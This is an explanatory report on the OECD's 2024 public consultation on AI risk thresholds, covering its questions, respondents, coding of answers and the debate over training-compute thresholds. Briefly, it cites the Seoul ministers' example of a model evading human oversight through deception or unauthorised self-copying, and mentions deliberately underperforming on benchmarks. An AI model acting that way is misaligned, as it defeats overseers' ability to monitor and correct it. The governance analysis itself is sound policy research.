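# The OECD's 2024 public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI

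## What did the OECD ask, and why in 2024?

Between 26 July and 1 October 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran a public consultation on "risk thresholds" for advanced artificial intelligence. A threshold here is a predefined point above which a system calls for extra scrutiny, mitigation or some other response. Anyone could answer the six open questions, which included whether the computing power that goes into a model is a sensible basis for a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 participants in the consultation and 166 in a separate survey of invited experts. It uses "advanced AI" to mean highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. "Frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI" are common names for much the same thing.

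The OECD is an international organisation of 38 member countries that works on economic and social policy. In a concept note, the OECD (2023) explained that in its AI work, committees of national delegates discuss policy, a secretariat does the daily work, and a network of outside experts gives informal advice. The Expert Group on AI Futures, part of that network, studies how AI may develop in the medium and long term, what good and harm could follow, and what governments might do about it. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, head of general digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery.

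The consultation appears to have grown out of the group's fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024. According to the OECD's summary (2024), the group by then had more than 65 members and had spent its first year listing 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. Rossi proposed narrower studies for the second year and gave AI risk thresholds as an example of a policy that would have to remain effective as the technology changed. Some members wanted work on the opportunities and limits of such thresholds. One suggested surveying experts outside the group, especially in academia and civil society, arguing that governments already regularly ask the private sector for advice. A month later the co-chairs and the secretariat opened the public consultation, and the expert survey followed in September.

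### What a threshold is

The OECD took its definition of a threshold from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose glossary entry *Thresholds* describes values that set decision points and control limits and so trigger action by management. In the blog post announcing the consultation, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD secretariat added that these values can reflect both technical factors (error rates, scale) and human values (social or legal norms).

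Participants in the expert group's November 2024 meeting compared risk thresholds to speed limits (OECD, 2025). They said a threshold makes sense where risk rises substantially past a certain value, as it does with speed, but may make less sense elsewhere. Some also separated two tasks that a speed limit obscures: deciding how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement, and finding out how much risk a system poses, which is a matter of evidence.

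Four types of threshold recur in the debate. The table defines each type, following Schuett and colleagues, and illustrates it with an invented analogy to cars.

| Type | What sets the point | If the worry were dangerous cars |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | The number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations) | Any car with an engine above a set size goes for an extra inspection |
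| Capability threshold | What the model can do, paired with the mitigations that would be adequate for it | A car that can exceed 200 km/h needs stronger brakes before anyone may sell it |
| Red line | A capability that counts as unacceptable whatever mitigations are in place | No car that can exceed 400 km/h may use public roads, whatever its brakes |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | No type of car may cause more than a set number of deaths per billion kilometres |

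Training compute is an easily measured proxy for the risk from an AI model, much as engine size is for the risk of road deaths. Developers can estimate it before training begins, but its link to harm is loose and indirect, because more compute tends to bring more capability and more capability may bring more risk. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, but it requires a credible estimate of probability. Aviation has such estimates. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that the chance of a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Advanced AI has little comparable data on past incidents.

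These are working definitions. Several come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), published on 20 June 2024, five weeks before the consultation opened. Schuett and colleagues warn that other people use "capability threshold" for the capability alone and treat the mitigations as a response to crossing it. That usage would let a regulator name the capability now and debate safeguards later, whereas the definition that pairs the two requires working out which safeguards would be good enough before the threshold is fully set. "Red line" has no agreed definition either.

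The consultation used the term even more loosely, applying "risk threshold" to thresholds of every type in its title and in four of its six questions. Its phrase "AI risk thresholds based on compute power" referred to training compute thresholds, which are not risk thresholds in the stricter vocabulary. The title of the 2025 paper did not include the word "risk".

### Why the question was live in 2024

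Governments and companies had already started to use thresholds by the summer of 2024, and they were using different kinds.

The most recent push came from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which followed the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They acknowledged a role for governments in identifying the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They gave two examples of models that could pose severe risks: one that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. Their list of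 criteria for judging risk covers capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse, deployment context and reach, but not training compute.

In its call the OECD wrote that 27 countries and 16 AI companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds", together with evaluation criteria and mitigation approaches. This overstates what the countries agreed to. Their ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with the private sector, civil society and academia to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. No country that signed promised to adopt or apply a threshold. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published the same day as the ministers' statement, made a similar overstatement. It opens with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" and mentions the ambition of developing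 proposals only in the next paragraph.

A day before the ministers signed, 16 companies had committed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists most of the large American developers among them, along with Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each firm without a safety framework was to publish one, explaining how it would measure the risks of its models, at what point severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and how it would keep below that point. The firms also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each firm would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary,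 and the OECD pointed out in its call that nobody could enforce them.

The terminology was already inconsistent. In the same British press release, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed agreement on "red lines" beyond which development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Under the later OECD study's definitions, these are capability thresholds, because a red line applies regardless of mitigations.

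The ministers' proposals and the companies' frameworks were both due by the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. A consultation that closed in the autumn could still feed into that meeting. The OECD listed Seoul first among the developments that had made thresholds a key area of focus, but it did not present its consultation as the proposals the ministers had promised.

European lawmakers, meanwhile, had set a compute threshold in law. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It describes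 training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time of writing, and the figure as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted later. The count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access. None of this applied yet while the consultation was open. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* gives 2 August 2025 as the starting date.

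The United States had set a threshold ten times higher, with lighter obligations. The executive order on AI printed in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These reports would cover the companies' training activities, who held the model's weights (the numerical values that make it up), how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The Secretary was to define which models the duty covered. Until then, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently did not think a given amount of compute was equally dangerous for every kind of model.

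The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

By contrast, the companies' own frameworks required them to act on certain findings about a model's capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had such policies before Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that every policy METR had studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, to replicate autonomously, or to automate AI research. The companies promised to use model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to check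 whether a model was nearing a threshold.

Anyone drafting policy in July 2024 therefore faced laws based on counts of computing operations, company policies based on tests of models' abilities, and a ministerial text about severe risk that didn't yet specify how to measure it. It was unclear whether these were competing approaches or parts of one scheme, and the OECD's questions address this fairly directly.

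### How the call framed compute

The OECD presented compute thresholds with caveats in its call. It described compute as "a proxy measure" for capability and said the wording of some policy documents suggested that such thresholds might be temporary, used until someone could identify and measure thresholds closer to capability. It also reported an unattributed criticism that current thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary" and could have unintended consequences. The summary of the June meeting attributes nearly the same criticism to "external experts".

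The point about temporary proxies only partly fits the two main legal texts, whose drafters treated compute as provisional but did not say that it would be dropped. The American figure was openly a stopgap, but the "technical conditions" that the order requested from the Secretary of Commerce could have been another number of operations. The European recital provides for the threshold to be changed and supplemented with benchmarks, but not for capability measures to replace it.

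Respondents who came to the questions through the announcement had already read that compute is a proxy and that critics find the numbers arbitrary, so their agreement with either point is weaker evidence than agreement from someone who had seen neither. Others may have answered without reading the announcement, since the page where people typed their answers, OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds*, had only a short introduction, the questions and a link to it.

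### The six questions

In close paraphrase, the OECD asked:

1. Which publications or other resources on AI risk thresholds have you found useful? Research on the subject was young and scattered, and this was a request for a reading list.
2. How far do you believe that thresholds based on compute power are appropriate for mitigating the risks of advanced AI? The European and American lines were the obvious targets. The wording leaves room for two readings, though. Someone may think compute a good way to pick out models for a closer look and a poor way to decide what safeguards they need, and would have to explain that in the answer.
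3. How far would other types of threshold, ones with no explicit tie to compute, be valuable, and what are they? Here the OECD wanted candidates. It had mentioned capabilities in the call but offered no menu to choose from.
4. How could governments or companies arrive at specific thresholds, and how could they measure real systems against them? These are separate problems. A regulator can choose a number for acceptable risk and still have no reliable way of telling which side of it a system falls on.
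5. What requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold? The existing examples were far apart, from filing a report with the US government to abandoning the model under the Seoul commitments.
6. What else should the OECD and its partners keep in mind when designing or implementing thresholds? This was the place for objections and for anything the other five had missed.

The OECD did not ask whether thresholds are the right tool, and had more or less answered that question in the call by writing that "Risk thresholds can help." Sceptics could object under the last question, or any other, but had to raise the point themselves. Schuett and colleagues also left this question out of their expert survey, and they write that the omission may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The same caution seems right for the consultation. The fourth question makes a smaller assumption,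 that governments and companies would set the thresholds, since it mentions no one else.

The format was deliberately open because, as Schuett and colleagues explain, the survey's 98 statements inevitably reflected certain viewpoints and blind spots, even if they were meant to be neutral, and free-text answers from the public could catch what the statements missed. The OECD also encouraged participants to discuss the questions with one another on the page. It said little about how it would use the answers, except that they would inform further research, analysis and "products" for policymakers and industry.

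### Dates and partners

Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, recorded at the time that the consultation opened on 26 July 2024 with a deadline of 10 September. The OECD later moved the deadline to 1 October, which lengthened the consultation from 46 days to 67. Schuett and colleagues date the consultation from 26 July to 1 October and the survey from mid-September to mid-October in the methods section of their 2025 paper, so the two overlapped for about two weeks. The paper's abstract gives "between August 2024 and October 2024", which loosely covers both.

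The secretariat showed the logos of the "collaborating organisations" that ran the consultation with the OECD, but did not list their names in the text. They probably included the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Robert Trager of the Initiative and Jonas Schuett of the Centre presented the preliminary results in November 2024 with Eunseo Dana Choi of the OECD secretariat, and all three co-wrote the 2025 paper. That paper also credits two unnamed "partners" with drafting policy papers on compute thresholds and risk thresholds, one of which is the June 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues.

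## Who responded, and how were the answers counted?

The OECD publicised the call through its blog post, by email and on LinkedIn. People answered the six questions by commenting on the OECD.AI website, except for one person who sent an anonymous answer by email. Schuett and colleagues explain that commenters had to log in with an account such as Google, Microsoft or Apple, or sign up for Disqus, a service that hosts comment threads.

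The way the OECD ran the consultation probably shaped the answers. The channels it used probably reached mostly people who already followed AI policy, and officials or company employees might have needed permission to post. The discussion was public, so later respondents could read earlier answers. When several people made the same point, some may have picked it up from the thread.

### The respondents

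Schuett and colleagues list the respondents by name in an appendix. They give no affiliations and note that the respondents do not necessarily represent the organisations they belong to. Other documents identify some of the respondents.

The best-known respondent is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and founder of the research institute Mila. Six weeks after the consultation closed, he presented the draft International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI at the OECD meeting where the study team previewed its results.

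Two other respondents had recently written papers on compute thresholds, one favourable and one critical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was then the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Its first author, Lennart Heim, gave his affiliation in the expert survey as RAND, an American research organisation. Sara Hooker wrote the critical paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. ITIF, an American technology think tank, cites it from the website of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, in an endnote to its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024).

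Several respondents came from civil society and research centres:

- Charbel-Raphael Segerie is executive director of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which works on AI safety research and education in Paris, according to the profile page OECD's *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*.
- Eva Behrens, of the International Center for Future Generations, is an author of CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which calls for "strict risk thresholds" like those for other high-risk technologies.
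- Tereza Zoumpalova later co-wrote *AI red lines* (2025) for The Future Society, a non-profit.
- Melissa Hopkins is probably the researcher of that name at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In March 2025 Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) sent NIST the centre's comments on a draft guide, *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

The industry respondents were Francesca Rossi of IBM and two staff members of ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies. Rossi was also a co-chair of the expert group behind the consultation.

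Many of the remaining entries are full names with nothing to show whether the person is a specialist or a private individual. Two respondents, Geetika and Matteo, gave only one name each. "Herp Derpingson" is evidently a pseudonym, and two entries are listed as "Anon1" and "Anon2".

The only organisation on the list is the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). No government appears, and neither does OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, although their employees could have answered under their own names. Frontier developers had some presence if one counts IBM and Cohere, which had both signed the Seoul commitments. Still, few of the organisations that would have to enforce thresholds or comply with them were represented. They were better represented in the expert survey, where some of the named participants worked for Microsoft, Google or government ministries.

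Schuett and colleagues do not break down the respondents by country, sector or gender. They describe the consultation as a chance for "the general public" to contribute, but many of the respondents whose work is known were specialists in AI or AI policy.

### Two submissions from organisations

Schuett and colleagues quote the comments only in short, anonymous extracts. One complete submission is public, a very short letter titled *Comments of ACT*, which Scarpelli and Sankararaman wrote on behalf of the trade association ACT. They support "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and urge the OECD to align with two of the association's own documents. One is a set of AI policy principles from November 2023, and the other, from May 2024, defines the roles of everyone who develops, distributes, deploys or uses AI in healthcare, so that they can share responsibility for safety and fairness.

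The letter answers none of the six questions directly and never mentions compute. An analyst could have counted the two documents as recommended reading but would have found little else to label.

ACT | The App Association gave its view on compute thresholds to the US Department of Commerce, not in its letter to the OECD. Its *October 2024* (2024), a roundup of 17 filings from that month, dates the OECD letter to 1 October, the day of the deadline. Ten days later the association commented on a proposed US rule that would require reports from developers of models above certain compute thresholds. It urged the department to keep the scope narrow so that the rule would not affect more companies than anticipated. The consultation's figures don't include this view unless the association's staff also raised it on the OECD's page.

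CAIDP's submission has the same date. CAIDP lists it on its website as "Comments to OECD on AI Risks (October 1, 2024)". The organisation regularly sends recommendations to governments and international organisations, and in 2021 it sent the OECD a statement on the classification of AI systems.

### From comments to counts

Two policy analysts turned the comments into numbers. Schuett and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

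1. The analysts reviewed the comments together, looked for themes and drafted a coding manual, which is a guide to the topics and labels. The topics were the benefits and limitations of compute thresholds, other types of threshold, whether the two complement each other, how to set thresholds, and government oversight once a system exceeds one.
2. Each analyst then labelled the comments alone. On most topics a comment could receive several labels. On whether compute and other thresholds complement each other, it could receive only one.
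3. They met, grouped similar labels and settled on a final list.
4. They checked how far their labelling agreed and resolved the remaining differences.

Each published figure is the number of participants whose answers received a given label. A participant who wrote that compute is easy to count and easy to enforce but is a poor measure of danger would be counted under two advantages and one limitation. At least one participant must have been counted under more than one advantage, because the counts for the seven advantages of compute thresholds (19, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and 1) add up to 47, and there were only 45 participants.

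The topic that allowed only one label per participant is easier to interpret. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other types, three thought compute was sufficient by itself, and four strongly opposed using it. These three groups are probably the single-choice labels, which would account for 33 of the 45 participants. The other 12 presumably did not address the matter or gave no view that the analysts could classify.

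The consultation counts measure how many participants thought a point worth raising, so a low count does not imply that most people disagreed. Six participants mentioned that compute thresholds are enforceable, but nobody asked the other 39 whether they agreed. In the expert survey, by contrast, participants rated ready-made statements, so a low score indicates disagreement.

Grouping labels also loses some detail. Fourteen participants worried that compute thresholds could quickly become outdated. Schuett and colleagues list three reasons under that one count: more efficient models, inconsistent limits across bills, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Better training methods would make a fixed threshold outdated even if every developer acted in good faith, whereas Goodhart's law is about people aiming for the measure. Readers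 can't tell from the total how many of the 14 had each problem in mind.

Schuett and colleagues also do not report how often the two analysts agreed before settling their differences. Researchers often publish a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the counts depend on the analysts' judgement. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity may remain.

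The team ran a separate analysis that pooled the consultation comments with the written remarks from the expert survey. Three analysts reviewed the responses independently and kept only those that at least two of them found relevant to a theme. They then sorted the responses into categories and chose illustrative quotations. The paper's discussion section draws on this analysis, and "participants" there can mean members of either group. The consultation counts come from the two-analyst process.

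### Numbers that do not match

Schuett and colleagues report 45 participants, but their appendix has 47 entries. The OECD had already given the figure of 45 at the November 2024 meeting, so a slip in the later paper probably doesn't explain the difference. Leaving out Anon1 and Anon2 would give 45, but the 45 include the person who emailed anonymously. Counting the trade association's two signatories as one submission gives 46, and also dropping one anonymous entry would give 45, but this is guesswork.

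The reported overlap between the two exercises has a similar problem. A footnote gives the number of people who took part in both as three, counting only those who agreed to be named as survey participants. But at least four names appear in both lists: Bengio, Heim, Segerie and Tom David. The team may have missed Segerie, because he shares a line with a colleague in the survey list. The true overlap could be larger, since 111 survey participants did not agree to be named.

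An error of one or two people would hardly change any finding. The overlap matters more for interpreting the results, because any agreement between the consultation and the survey partly reflects the same people's opinions. Schuett and colleagues also thank Bengio, Heim and Segerie, among others, for feedback, suggestions and support.

### Forty-five volunteers

The study describes its results as "suggestive rather than authoritative". The limitations it lists concern the survey's sample, the wording of terms and statements, and the coding. Arguably the consultation's main weakness is who chose to answer it, which the study does not discuss.

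The consultation's respondents chose themselves, so a margin of error can't be calculated for their answers, and more volunteers would not have fixed that. People with strong opinions, a professional interest or a paper to recommend had more reason to log in than people who were content with existing thresholds or had never heard of them. Even in a random sample of 45, the margin of error for a view held by half the sample would be about 15 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level.

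The 26 people who wanted compute combined with other measures were 58% of the total, but that percentage can't be applied to the public. Small differences between counts also mean little, because one person is more than 2% of the total.

The consultation is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is. One well-argued comment is enough to show that an objection exists and deserves an answer, whoever wrote it. Even a small, self-selected group can raise ideas that the survey's statements missed. Large gaps in the counts also give some indication of this group's views. In the thread, 25 people, not necessarily independently, called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and only three thought it sufficient alone, so the balance of opinion there is fairly clear.

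### The reading list

The first question asked for useful publications. Participants recommended 79 resources, which Schuett and colleagues divide into 37 academic papers; 14 blog posts or websites; 13 government reports, regulations or guidance documents; 12 industry reports; and two others. These categories add up to 78, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

| Most frequently cited resource | Participants citing it | Connection to the consultation |
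|---|---|---|
| *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues) | 11 | Schuett, a co-author, later led the OECD study |
| *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler) | 8 | Heim was a respondent |
| *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker) | 7 | Hooker was a respondent |
| EU AI Act | 5 | The OECD cited it in the announcement |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 5 | The OECD took its definition of a threshold from NIST |

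The two top-ranked papers are the policy papers that the project's partners drafted, and Leonie Koessler is an author of both. Respondents unsurprisingly knew this work, and authors could recommend their own papers. The ranking is a guide to what this circle was reading in the summer of 2024, but a citation need not mean agreement.

The three leading papers were only months old, having appeared between May and July of that year. Respondents also cited work on measuring AI risk in finance, on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and on preparing governments for AI emergencies. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which was also cited, argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

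## What did respondents say for and against compute thresholds?

Most respondents who took a position on compute thresholds wanted to keep them and add something else. They disagreed more about what should happen after a model's training operations are counted than about whether to count them.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. Total training compute (C) is therefore about six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D):

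C ≈ 6 × N × D

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this standard approximation to compare open models.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has roughly 70 billion parameters, on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The estimate for a model of that size is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. Meta trained the largest model in the same family, Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published on 23 July 2024, three days before the consultation opened, reports the same figure.

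Someone who knows the hardware can check a training compute figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B in a week would have taken about 200,000 chips. Chips run below their maximum in practice, so the true number would be higher.

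For some designs, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. One such model, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* does, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The lower figure is the better estimate of the operations the chips performed, but a developer needs to know which one the regulator wants.

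### What the respondents wrote

Schuett and colleagues counted these points in the consultation:

| Point about compute thresholds | Participants |
|---|---|
| **For** | |
| Compute tracks capability, so a threshold works before development and deployment | 19 |
| Quantifiable | 12 |
| Enforceable | 6 |
| Simple | 3 |
| Externally verifiable | 3 |
| Objective | 3 |
| Equitable | 1 |
| **Against** | |
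| Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk | 25 |
| A threshold can quickly become outdated | 14 |
| A threshold could reduce oversight | 4 |

The most common arguments for and against compute thresholds are compatible. Compute can be a fair guide to what a model can do but a poor guide to how much harm it will cause, because harm also depends on safeguards, users and where a company deploys the model. Respondents who worried about reduced oversight were concerned about models that need little compute but already pose significant risks. A regulator that monitored only the largest training runs would miss these models.

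One respondent pointed out that compute also reflects cost, so a threshold can target well-resourced companies and spare smaller ones. This argument concerns who can afford regulation, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

Two of the published comments closely follow the papers at the top of the reading list. One respondent called compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. The same sentence appears in Heim and Koessler's executive summary. Another warned that a threshold set too high would be "decorative", in a passage that closely resembles one in Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Heim and Hooker both took part in the consultation, so they may have been quoting themselves, or other respondents may have borrowed their words. Either way, these comments aren't independent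 support for the papers' arguments.

Of the 33 respondents with a recorded position, 29 accepted some role for compute and four strongly opposed it. Among the 29, 26 wanted compute combined with other measures and three thought it sufficient. The invited experts also widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

This agreement was easy to miss because the OECD's question was worded so ambiguously that two people who favoured the same law could give opposite answers. The two leading papers show how much disagreement remains once the threshold's role is clear.

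### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on three linked correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors, in a fairly regular way that researchers describe with "scaling laws". A lower loss tends to accompany better performance on useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals, and people rely on them more heavily, so failures matter more. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these correlations is perfect, and note that on some tasks performance has worsened as models grew.

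They argue that compute is still worth using because it has practical advantages that better measures of risk lack. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so a government can require protection against theft of the model during training. A cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. It is also hard to game. A company can deliberately do badly on a benchmark and still have a powerful model, but cutting training compute while changing nothing else produces a weaker model.

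Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. Their estimates assume an optimistic rental price and leave out staff and experiments, but even these sums are more than most start-ups and university groups can afford.

Their main principle is that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that impose little burden and can be reversed. Crossing a compute threshold should bring the model to the government's attention and require the company to study the model's risks. Tests of the model would then determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as security for the model's weights, could start at the compute threshold, but the company should be able to drop them if the tests find little danger.

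Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. Reaching that number triggers the assessment but does not itself show that a platform is dangerous. Heim and Koessler would also leave compute thresholds out of most AI law, because a biased hiring system or a breach of copyright does harm whatever the size of the model.

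The choice of threshold depends on which models a government wants to cover. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American threshold was above these models and would cover only the next generation, at the risk of missing dangerous models that already existed. The European threshold covered the most advanced existing models. A threshold of 10^24 would have added a margin of safety, but it would also have covered many models that would probably turn out to be harmless.

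Compute thresholds are hard to keep up to date. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the same improvements let more small developers reach that capability, so a lower threshold would cover start-ups and academics. Better knowledge of the risks, or better defences against them, could justify raising it. Heim and Koessler therefore do not think the threshold should simply fall as training becomes more efficient.

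### A weak and shifting link

Hooker disputes the reasoning behind compute thresholds, starting with the link between compute and performance. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Some small models also easily outperformed much larger ones: Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, better training methods and new designs.

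Hooker compares models by parameters, but the laws count operations, which leaves a gap in this evidence. A small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it for long enough. *UberWeb* puts Qwen3-8B, which had 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, over a quarter of the total for the 70-billion-parameter example above. Meta deliberately trained its smaller Llama models for much longer than would have made the most efficient use of training compute. Some of the rise of small models therefore came from spending compute on more data instead of more parameters.

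Hooker's point still holds when models are compared by training operations, however. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on nine trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3 70B took roughly a third as much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports scores for both models on ten benchmarks, and Llama scored higher on nine. Meta chose the benchmarks, but Llama was at least competitive with Nemotron even though only Nemotron was above the European threshold.

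The same results also support Heim and Koessler. Llama 3.1 405B used about six times as much compute as Llama 3 70B and beat it on all 16 benchmarks in the comparison, though often by modest margins, such as 87.3% against 83.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Compute was a good guide to the order of these two models from the same developer, but a worse one when the developers and their methods differed.

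Hooker's second argument is that compute thresholds largely miss changes made to a model after the main training run. A developer can fine-tune a model, give it tools, let it search documents or have it produce many answers and select the best. Both papers cite an estimate that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The top of that range exceeds the gap between the European and American thresholds. Safety training can also change a model's risk while adding little to the compute count, so a regulator using compute alone would treat a model with safety training and one without it as equally risky.

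A third problem is that scaling laws describe loss well but predict particular abilities much less reliably, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Hooker notes that writing code is an exception, improving fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute. A regulator choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 would need to know where dangerous abilities appear, and Hooker says neither government had justified its number.

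Hooker also found the rules for counting compute too loose. Neither the American order nor the EU Act made clear whether to add up the compute of several models that work together, or how to trace a model that one developer trains and another improves. A developer could avoid the lower American threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without posing a clearly different risk from earlier models. A single threshold could also penalise multilingual models, which tend to need more compute for each language they cover.

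Cohere's policy primer turns these arguments into advice for governments. It compares compute to wattage, since the same wattage is harmless in a lightbulb and dangerous in a loose live wire. Cohere's main practical concern is that developers would work to stay under the threshold while their safety teams neglected known problems such as bias and misinformation. Hooker headed Cohere's research lab at the time, so the essay and the primer are better read as one case than as two. Cohere also develops models and has a commercial interest in where thresholds are set.

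Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year a regulator would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks it cares about, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU's poverty line is similarly relative, at 60% of median income. Compute could remain part of the index if regulators standardised how they count it. Hooker's position is therefore closer to that of the 26 respondents who wanted a combination than to that of the four who strongly opposed compute.

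The proposal's fixed percentage would give the regulator a predictable workload, but the top tenth of models could all be harmless, or many of the models below them could be dangerous too. Someone would also have to score every model before ranking them, and compute counts are attractive mainly because they avoid that work.

### How each side answers the other

Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker's essay identifies relevant challenges, but say that it lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for and does not accurately describe the laws that use them. The American order mostly required companies to report information. In the EU, a company can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. On this reading, neither the US nor the EU treated the number of operations as a final judgement of how dangerous a model is.

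They reply that efficiency would probably change gradually, which would give governments time to revise the threshold. A law could also tie its threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This threshold would move, like Hooker's, but would be based only on compute.

Another possible fix is to measure "effective compute", which accounts for better training methods as well as the number of operations. If a model performs as though it had been trained with four times the compute, its compute would be multiplied by four. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure for now, because researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use or when to apply it. The calculation could also reveal a company's technical advances to its competitors.

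Heim and Koessler give a similar answer on post-training improvements. These raise the abilities of large models as well as small ones, so the order of models by ability should stay much the same. They do not expect a model to "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training compute.

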